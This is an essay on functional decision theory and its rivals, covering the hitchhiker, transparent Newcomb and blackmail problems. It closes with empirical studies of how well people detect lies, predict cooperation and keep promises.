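Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be confident that the other shows it too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link "subjunctive dependence", which holds between two things when both depend on the output of the same function. The colours of two calculators that happen to be pink aren't linked in this way, because if one owner had bought a green calculator instead, the other calculator would still be pink.

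An accurate predictor's model of the player is like a second calculator that gives the same answer as the player. If the model is imperfect, the link between the two answers is weaker. No signal travels back in time, and a follower of FDT knows that she can't move the money. But she thinks that if she imagines her procedure giving a different answer today, she should also imagine that an accurate calculation of it yesterday gave that same answer.

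In the hitchhiker problem, the driver only reads faces, so it is less obvious where the second calculator is. It seems to be the traveller herself, who works out in the desert what she will do in town. The driver can tell whether her promise matches her answer. The link therefore depends on whether she can foresee her own choice, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she can.

FDT therefore differs from evidential decision theory (EDT). Suppose a predictor looks only for a gene that happens to be common among one-boxers. The gene isn't calculating anything, so under FDT the player should take both boxes, however good the predictor's record is. A follower of EDT needs to know only the record, but a follower of FDT also needs some idea of how the predictor works, which Nozick's problem doesn't specify.

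Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a woman who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. She gets a letter from an honest and infallible predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. He writes that he sent it because either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would show that she has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because their response to the letter doesn't affect whether there are termites.

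FDT's weak point is that it requires an agent to imagine logical impossibilities when she compares her options. Her decision function can have only one output for a given input, just as 6288 + 1048 can have only one answer, so any other output she considers is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and call this their theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They point out that mathematicians discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. That comparison helps while the agent doesn't yet know what she will conclude, but less once she is sure of her answer, as they expect a follower of FDT to be.

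*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the 2023 paper that restated the transparent Newcomb problem, describes this as an "epistemic problem". Researchers can find out what an act causes by running a randomised trial, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to find out what depends on the output of a decision procedure. The puzzles include this information, but a person making a real decision would have to guess.

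### What the traveller does with the knowledge that she has arrived

The traveller in town knows that she got a lift. Followers of CDT and EDT take this as given, so they compare losing $1,000 with losing nothing. A follower of FDT uses this knowledge only to identify her decision, which is what to do in town after a lift. She then compares paying with not paying as if she did not know whether the driver had stopped for her.

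With a driver who is right 99 per cent of the time, she is back to the averages for payers and refusers, counted from being left in the desert:

paying = 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

refusing = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

So she pays. If she took her rescue as given, both probabilities would become 1. Paying would then be worth $999,000 and refusing $1,000,000, so she would refuse. The advice to pay holds only if she leaves the probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01 after she has seen the town.

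Put in words, the two theories give her these quantities to compare for each act:

CDT: the expected value of setting her act, given what she has observed

FDT: the expected value of setting her procedure's output for what she has observed

Both lines include what she has observed, but it changes how likely she thinks the rescue is only in the first. Yudkowsky and Soares are not perfectly clear about this. When they discuss the transparent Newcomb problem, one of their formulas takes the full box as given, but their calculation doesn't. If it did, it would favour taking both boxes.

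The result holds even if the driver predicts much less accurately. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, the driver is right 70 per cent of the time. If a free rescue here counts as zero, the expected value of paying is −$300,700 and that of refusing is −$700,000.

The traveller's reasoning still sounds peculiar. Standing beside the cash machine, she thinks that if she refused to pay, she would probably be dying in the desert, though she can see that she isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she uses these imagined situations to make a choice and doesn't believe they are real. They add that causalists imagine impossible things too. A two-boxer who faces a perfect predictor supposes that the predictor would have been wrong if he had taken one box.

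This reply works better for perfect predictors than for ordinary ones. If the driver is right only 99 per cent of the time, a causalist who imagines the driver making a mistake is imagining something unlikely but possible, whereas the follower of FDT is imagining something she can see is false.

### Choosing a policy is not enough

To act as she would have bound herself to act, an agent must choose a *policy*, a rule that fixes what she does in each situation she might face. She must also stop taking her observations as given when she compares policies. People often describe FDT and similar theories as choosing a policy instead of a single act, but the causal-graph paper shows that this description leaves out the second requirement, which is the important one. If the traveller asks which policy is best given that she is now in town, a policy of paying in town still costs her $1,000 and gains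 her nothing, so she refuses.

The paper uses "updateless" for theories that do both and "updateful" for theories that judge acts in the light of what the agent has seen. This is a separate matter from whether she looks at evidence, physical causes or the logical links that FDT relies on. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million in view | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
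|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defects |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |

In the middle column, every updateless theory favours leaving the $1,000 behind and every updateful theory favours taking it. The logical links make no difference there, but they matter in the last column, where an updateless causalist defects because changing her own policy would not physically change her twin's.

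So the case for paying the driver depends less on FDT than it first appears. A traveller can pay without believing anything about mathematical functions or impossible outputs, but she must believe that she should sometimes choose as if she didn't know something she knows. The paper suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT requires only information about correlations, and the two theories seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

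Updateless CDT favours taking one box in fewer cases. It does so because the player's policy is one of the physical causes of the prediction. If the prediction was made before the player was born, her policy can't have caused it, and updateless CDT would presumably favour taking both boxes.

FDT's answer is less clear in the toxin puzzle, because it depends on how closely the agent's intention is tied to her later act. If she can intend to drink only when her procedure will lead her to drink, then she gets the million only if she drinks, so a follower of FDT drinks. But under Kavka's rules, a sincere intention to drink earns her the million even if she later changes her mind. If her procedure could produce the intention at midnight and a refusal in the afternoon, that combination would be better still.

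### Arguments for leaving the $1,000 in view

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that paying the driver is "precisely equivalent" to taking one box when both boxes are transparent. The driver and the predictor each provide a benefit worth $1,000,000 if they predict that the agent will give up $1,000, in one case on reaching town and in the other on seeing two full boxes.

The arithmetic supports them. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and a player who takes the $1,000 if the second box is empty, the policies are worth:

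leaving the $1,000 when the million is there = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

taking both boxes = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Each figure is exactly $1,000 higher than the corresponding figure for the hitchhiker, because the player can always take home at least $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people who would pay the driver will come to accept one-boxing too. But people can also reason in the opposite direction. According to Greene, Arntzenius calls people "insane" if they would leave the $1,000 when they can see the million. Someone who agrees with Arntzenius and accepts the equivalence should conclude that the traveller ought to keep her money. So Yudkowsky and Soares also need arguments that don't start from intuitions about either case.

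One argument for choosing the best policy is based on precommitment. With enough warning, followers of both CDT and EDT would bind themselves to take only one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and often costs money, while a follower of FDT gets the same result without binding herself, even if she had never heard of the game beforehand.

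But binding oneself before the prediction gets the predictor to fill the box, while acting as though bound afterwards does not. By the time the player sees the million, the prediction has already been made, and her act doesn't make her any more predictable. This is Levy's objection to Gauthier again, and the argument from precommitment doesn't answer it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think a correct theory of rationality should endorse its own use, and CDT doesn't. A causalist who could rewrite her own way of deciding would stop using CDT in problems where the prediction hasn't been made yet, but keep it where the prediction has already been made. Burgess and Joyce accept that a rational person may show this kind of inconsistency over time. If they are right, the rewriting is just another useful precommitment and doesn't show that CDT was wrong about the acts.

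The argument from the value of information relies on a familiar principle in economics, that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. A follower of EDT violates this principle because she takes one box if she can't see the contents and both if she can. Provided the predictor takes the blindfold into account, wearing one raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. A follower of FDT would rather look. She expects $990,000 if the second box is closed and $990,010 if it is open, because she can see if the predictor has mistakenly left it empty and take the $1,000.

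This is a good argument against EDT, but it doesn't count against CDT in this problem, because a causalist takes both boxes and expects $11,000 with or without a blindfold.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments get their force from a simpler one, that followers of FDT get more of what they want. This is the "why ain'cha rich?" argument again. They ask readers to imagine hiding decision theory books from a beloved daughter in case she learned the correct theory and suffered for it.

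Followers of FDT also deny that dominance gives causalists an independent reply. Which act dominates depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine switching acts, as in the dispute over backtracking. Causalists hold the prediction fixed, while followers of FDT hold fixed the match between the prediction and the act, so they think the appeal to dominance merely restates CDT. This is a fair point about the argument's logic, but most people find it easier to hold the contents of a box fixed than a correlation, and would want a reason to change.

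### Greene's case for judging theories by results

Greene tries to explain why success should count at all. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who described a game in which two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Under ordinary game theory, they have no reason to favour either word, so they should choose at random and will win half the time. In practice a large majority say "heads", so players win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever the reasoning behind it.

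Greene likewise wants to test decision theories the way a pharmacologist tests drugs. The experimenter varies one thing, controls for whatever that thing can't affect, and compares the average results. These are thought experiments, since the description of a problem already fixes who wins what.

In Newcomb's problem, everything depends on what the experimenter varies:

- If she varies the *act*, the experiment begins when the player chooses. The prediction is already fixed, and players who take both boxes get $1,000 more than they otherwise would.
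- If she varies the player's *decision theory*, the experiment begins when the player adopts it. The predictor then responds to the theory, and players whose theory favours one box get far more.

Both experiments measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers needn't disagree about causation, but rather disagree about what to test. His approach also avoids the usual problem with EDT. In cases like Spohn's second smoking story, neither quitting nor adopting a theory that favours quitting will remove the cause of the cancer, so both experiments support smoking.

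He requires that the people in the experiment have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, and that their rewards not depend directly on which theory they use. We learn nothing about CDT from a demon who kills everyone who follows it, just as we learn nothing about a flu treatment by poisoning everyone who takes it. Newcomb's predictor is different because she rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

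Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar line between fair and unfair problems, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. But they admit they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an agent who follows FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might not. The claim that FDT wins in every fair problem is hard to check until someone can explain exactly why this problem doesn't count.

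Greene tests theories instead of acts because false beliefs, physical weakness and bad luck can all stop people from getting what they want, and it would be odd if rationality were another obstacle. But the comparison with medicine only partly supports his view, because a patient takes a drug before it helps her. The traveller in town is more like a patient who has already recovered and is deciding whether to take one last unpleasant tablet that can no longer do her any good. It may be true that the doctor would never have started treating someone who was going to skip it, but she can accept this and still ask what taking it would achieve.

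Greene also criticizes the existing theories that put success first. Gauthier doesn't specify the time from which an agent should judge her plans, and McClennen's agent does badly if nobody warns her to make a resolution. In Meacham's cohesive theory, the agent chooses using the beliefs she had before she had any evidence. On a causal reading, her choice then depends on how likely it is that the predictor hasn't yet made the prediction. In the standard problem, with a nearly perfect predictor, she should take both boxes if that probability is below about 0.001, but nobody knows what probability a person without any evidence should give it.

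Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem because it doesn't depend on time. But his own test doesn't support FDT in every case. If the predictor made the forecast before the player was born, no theory that she adopts can influence it. Greene says that comparing winnings in such a case tests whatever produced the player, not the rationality of her decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares would still have her leave the $1,000 behind.

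### An evolutionary simulation

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper used computer simulations of evolution to compare followers of FDT and CDT. Agents play a game many times in each generation. Then 1 per cent of the population reproduces, with the highest earners most likely to reproduce, and 1 per cent dies, with the lowest earners most likely to die. Another 0.1 per cent switch to a random type.

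One of the games was the transparent Newcomb problem, which Topper also treats as equivalent to the hitchhiker. He began with 3,000 agents, half of each type, and a predictor who was right 99 per cent of the time. The prizes were 10,000 and 1,000. Followers of FDT quickly took over, and even when the population started with only causalists, FDT followers had taken over after 200 generations.

This is because an agent who leaves the smaller prize when the larger one is there averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 a round, while an agent who takes both averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100.

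Topper then chose the prizes at random, along with an accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent. Followers of FDT took over in three of six runs, and the lowest accuracy in those three was 68.9 per cent. The accuracy needed to make leaving a prize behind worthwhile rises steeply as the prizes get closer in value. If the smaller prize is half the larger, the predictor must be right more than two thirds of the time. Below the required accuracy, a follower of FDT takes both prizes too, so neither type has an advantage.

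He also ran an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 agents, divided equally among FDT agents, agents who always cooperated and agents who always defected, as causalists would. Two cooperators got 7 each, two defectors got 4 each, and when only one agent defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Each agent could recognise the other's type 90 per cent of the time, and FDT agents cooperated only with those they took to be FDT agents. In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1.

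Followers of FDT needed to recognise each other about 65 per cent of the time to take over the population. At 60 per cent or below, they always defected and did no better than causalists. When causalists began as 90 per cent of the population, followers of FDT still took over eventually, but only because random switching kept adding more of them. Without it, the ratio of causalists to followers of FDT stayed at about nine to one.

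These results show that a willingness to leave money behind can spread when others can predict it. Causalists already accept that people with this disposition get richer, so the simulations don't give them much reason to change their minds. The simulations also don't show that FDT is the right account of why people should leave the money. In the Newcomb game, agents who took one box out of habit or honesty would have earned exactly as much as followers of FDT, but Topper didn't include any such agents.

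### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

The traveller who pays gives up $1,000 after gaining a life worth $1,000,000. FDT can also require someone to accept a huge loss when she has gained nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give an example, in which a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then receives a letter saying that the program is running.

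Followers of CDT and EDT pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A follower of FDT refuses. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, this costs nothing, because nobody who would refuse ever gets a letter. But suppose there is a 0.09 per cent chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The two policies then cost, on average:

paying = $1,000

refusing = 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

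So a follower of FDT should refuse to pay even after she receives the letter. By then she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will certainly cost her $1,000,000. She could avoid this loss by paying $1,000, but she refuses because the policy of refusing was $100 cheaper on average.

This is much like the case of Parfit's man on the island, who dies for a coconut. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the victim should pay, because she would lose $1,000,000 by sticking to her policy but would have lost only $1,000 if she had never had it. FDT seems to have the same problem with nuclear deterrence as Gauthier's earlier view, because a government that followed FDT would retaliate after an attack if its rival could predict that it would and the chances of attack were the same as in the earlier example.

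Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the victim can't make an exception for herself. If her procedure led her to pay whenever a letter arrived, the blackmailer would predict this and send one. They think it is good to be the kind of person who refuses, and that the rare victim who gets a letter anyway is unlucky.

They also consider the charge that followers of FDT are deluded about what they control, since they act as if they could change a mathematical function or the past. They answer that causalists are no better off in a deterministic world, where a causalist can perform only one act but still chooses by imagining that she might perform others. If she may do that, they see no reason why a follower of FDT may not imagine a different output for her own function. Still, they grant that refusing the blackmailer is an odd conclusion, and that enough odd conclusions might be grounds for expecting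 FDT to fail in some fair test nobody has thought of yet.

The answer about control seems to me the stronger of the two, but it only removes an objection.

The point about exceptions gives the victim no reason to refuse, though it explains why she would have wanted, before the letter came, to be someone who refuses. Once she reads the letter, she knows she is one of the nine refusers in ten thousand whom the blackmailer misjudged. To justify refusing, she has to judge her choice by an average over situations she knows she isn't in.

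The traveller who pays her fare because she follows FDT relies on the same principle, and the theory does not limit that principle to small sums.

A follower of FDT also needs to know a great deal about her predictor. By FDT, a blackmail victim should refuse to pay, and so lose $1,000,000, if the blackmailer misjudges nine in ten thousand refusers, but she should pay if the number is eleven, because a policy of refusing would then cost $1,100 on average.

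## How well can people read one another's intentions?

Real people read each other far less accurately than that blackmailer does. The case for paying the driver requires some accuracy, though not that much. If drivers' guesses were no better than chance, people who refuse to pay would do better than those who pay, and the three problems would have little to do with ordinary life.

### Transparent and translucent people

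Parfit's motorist is transparent, so any driver can tell that he would break his promise. Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* assumes only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can reliably but not infallibly tell what they are disposed to do. If q is again the chance of a lift for payers and r the chance for refusers, transparency means that q is 1 and r is 0, while translucency means only that q is larger than r.

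In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) offers a theory about why people might be translucent. He notes that a blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but that being known as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. He models what people would want if their tastes had developed to help them commit to things they will later find unattractive. These tastes are very different from the ones economists usually assume.

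Frank later developed the idea in a book about the emotions. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank thinks that emotions work as commitment devices. Guilt can stop someone from cheating even when she calculates that she would gain by it, and anger can make her punish a cheat even when doing so leaves her worse off.

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* applies this to Thomas Schelling's puzzle about a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but he doesn't believe her, because she would lose nothing by breaking her word. She is in the hitchhiker's position, with her freedom corresponding to his ride and her silence to his payment. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could report the other, but few victims have such a crime to confess. Frank argues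 that emotions often make such promises credible in real life.

An emotion can make a promise credible only if it makes the person want to keep her word and other people can see it. Parfit's motorist blushes because he is lying, but the blush doesn't make him want to pay. A traveller who would feel terrible about cheating but had a blank face would still be left behind by a driver who trusts only people he can read.

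People also have an incentive to fake the signs. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible evolutionary arms race. Frank argued that natural selection would favour closer scrutiny of others when cheats do more damage, but by the same reasoning it would favour better deception when there is more to gain from cheating. The two abilities could stay evenly matched, or either could get ahead. Frank's theory therefore doesn't establish how readable people are.

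### How often do people spot a lie?

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. On average, they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly classified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

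Bond and DePaulo don't regard this ability as trivial. Relative to the variation between judges, the effect is larger than about 60 per cent of the effects social psychologists have meta-analysed. But people are still far less accurate than Yudkowsky and Soares's driver, who is right 99 per cent of the time.

Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that Bond and DePaulo also looked at how well individuals detected lies. Most people scored close to 54 per cent, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The highest score was about 75 per cent, no better than the best score expected from guessing. These results give a traveller little reason to expect to meet an exceptionally good reader of faces, like the psychologist in Yudkowsky's story.

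People may fail to detect lies because they have false beliefs about how liars behave, an explanation that Hartwig and Bond discuss in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011). Or liars may do very little that gives them away. Psychologists have examined 158 possible signs of lying. Most had no connection with it, and the rest were generally weak. The second explanation is worse for Frank's theory, because even people who unlearned their false beliefs would have little to detect.

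The newest synthesis, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data. It focuses on people's bias towards believing what they hear and on experimenters' nearly universal use of equal numbers of lies and truths. The mix affects judges' accuracy because they recognise truths more often than lies. If nine statements in ten were true, judges with the success rates above would be right about 60 per cent of the time, and someone who believed everything would be right 90 per cent of the time. Neither would be any better at telling honest people from liars than with an equal mix. People believe 61 per cent of truths and 53 per cent of lies, and an honest traveller benefits only from that gap.

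### Is 54 per cent enough?

Suppose that a driver is right 54 per cent of the time about payers and refusers alike. The earlier hitchhiker formula then favours a policy of paying when

0.54 × (B − c) > 0.46 × B, that is, when c/B < 1 − 0.46/0.54, or about 0.148.

So paying does better only if the fare is less than about 15 per cent of the value of the rescue. If the rescue is worth $1,000,000, the averages are:

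| Fare | Travellers who would pay | Travellers who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $539,460 | $460,000 |
| $100,000 | $486,000 | $460,000 |
| $200,000 | $432,000 | $460,000 |

At the usual fare of $1,000, being honest is worth nearly $80,000 even with this driver. With an equally accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem, leaving the smaller prize is the better policy only if that prize is worth less than 8 per cent of the larger one.

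People judging whether someone is lying are more trusting than this driver. If he believed 61 per cent of payers and 53 per cent of refusers, as Bond and DePaulo's figures suggest, payers would do better on average than refusers only if the fare were below about 13 per cent of the rescue's value.

These sums assume that the driver acts on his impression, but a selfish driver who knew how unreliable it was might not. Suppose half of all travellers would pay. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, about 54 per cent of the travellers he believes would pay, as would about 45 per cent of those he doesn't. His impression should therefore affect his decision only if the trip costs him between 45 and 54 per cent of the fare. He should take everyone if it costs less, in which case refusers do better than payers, and nobody if it costs more.

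Even a driver who is weak at detecting intentions can be accurate enough for the hitchhiker to benefit from honesty, but only if the driver relies on his judgment more than he should. Repeated dealings might help, since a small advantage adds up over many passengers, but a single driver in a desert has little reason to study anyone's face.

Like the earlier thresholds, these figures don't show which act is rational once the traveller is in town.

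### Predicting what strangers will do

The driver needs to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay, so experiments in which people predict each other's choices are closer to his problem than lie-detection experiments are.

Frank ran one of these experiments with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Their 99 participants, who hadn't met before, talked in groups of three for half an hour and then played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Players got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player also predicted what the other two would do. Everyone knew about the game before the conversation, so people who meant to defect had a good reason to seem cooperative.

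In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined this experiment with two replications by other researchers and three of their own. Altogether, about 700 students made nearly 1,400 predictions after talking for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of up to four.

Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that she predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means her predictions are no better than chance. The combined ratio was 2.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

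If players were equally accurate about cooperators and defectors, they would have been right about 60 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval of about 54 to 65 per cent. So people seem to do somewhat better here than at spotting lies, though the low end of that range is no better. If a driver were right 60 per cent of the time about both kinds of traveller, paying would be the better policy for fares up to about a third of the value of the rescue.

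That is probably too generous, because the players predicted cooperation too often. If they expected it from 80 per cent of cooperators, the same odds ratio would mean they also expected it from about 65 per cent of defectors, and the limit on the fare would fall to about 19 per cent.

The individual studies also disagreed by more than chance would explain. The first of the three new experiments found no ability, with an odds ratio of 0.90, while the other two had ratios of 2.19 and 4.00. Sparks and colleagues note that the first experiment used the largest groups, which may have given people less chance to get to know each other. They left out players who openly promised to defect, whose partners all believed them, so the combined figure doesn't include the easiest predictions.

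Their data also provide tentative evidence that people succeeded more because they were good at noticing defectors than because cooperators were good at showing their intentions. If that is right, it fits Frank's theory less well, because in his theory trustworthy people gain by being recognisable.

The comparison with the hitchhiker has limits. The students played for small sums, and each chose without knowing what their partner had chosen, whereas the traveller in town already has her lift. Some players also knew each other, and even strangers at the same university could expect to meet again, so they may have cooperated to protect their reputations. A traveller who pays for that reason is paying for a future benefit rather than for the lift she has already had.

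### Why do people keep promises?

Economists study promises with trust games, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then share the gains or keep them. If the second player has promised to share, she can break the promise without penalty. When she chooses, the first player has already trusted her, so sharing can't affect whether she gets the benefit. This makes the game very similar to the hitchhiker problem.

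Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises & Partnership*, designed an experiment to observe promises, lies and the players' beliefs about each other. They found that promises increased trustworthy behaviour. They attribute this to "guilt aversion", in which people try to live up to what they think others expect of them because they would feel guilty if they didn't. On this account, a promise works by raising the first player's expectations, because the second player knows she expects more and would feel worse about disappointing her.

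People might instead keep their promises because the experimenter is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this by repeating the experiment with a double-blind procedure designed to remove such outside influence. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, which the *Comment* takes as strong evidence that the motive is internal. That is reasonable, although the test could have missed a small difference. People may also behave as if others can see them even when no one is watching. Sparks and colleagues mention experiments in which even pictures of eyes made people more cooperative.

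Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, questions the explanation that people keep promises because they dislike disappointing others' expectations. If that were the only motive, someone whose partner expects payment because somebody else promised it should be as willing to pay as if she had made the promise herself. If she cares about keeping her own word, she should be less willing. Vanberg ran an experiment to separate these motives and found that changes in expectations couldn't account for the effect of promises. He concludes that people seem to have a preference for keeping promises for its own sake.

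These experiments provide evidence about people's motives but very little about whether others can detect their intentions. A player may trust a promise just because she knows that people often keep their promises, without having read her partner at all. She would then trust a liar who made the same promise equally. So a high rate of promise-keeping doesn't show that drivers can tell payers from refusers.

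The motives also change the payoffs. If keeping a $1,000 fare would make a traveller feel as bad as losing $1,500, she would pay even if she followed causal decision theory, and her case no longer fits the schema.

Gauthier expected societies to bring people up to feel guilty about cheating, but he left such feelings out of his argument because he wanted it to work for people who didn't have them. MacIntosh (1989) argues in *Two Gauthiers?* that this leaves him with a dilemma about what a cooperative disposition is. If it is a mechanism that makes people cooperate regardless of what they want at the time, their cooperation is hardly voluntary or rational. If it is a preference for cooperating with others who have the same preference, they are doing what they most want and so aren't restraining themselves.

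Vanberg's participants seem to fit the second description at least partly. But not everyone cares that much about keeping their word. A traveller who would feel only $500 worth of guilt about cheating the driver still has the original problem, with a net cost of $500 instead of $1,000.
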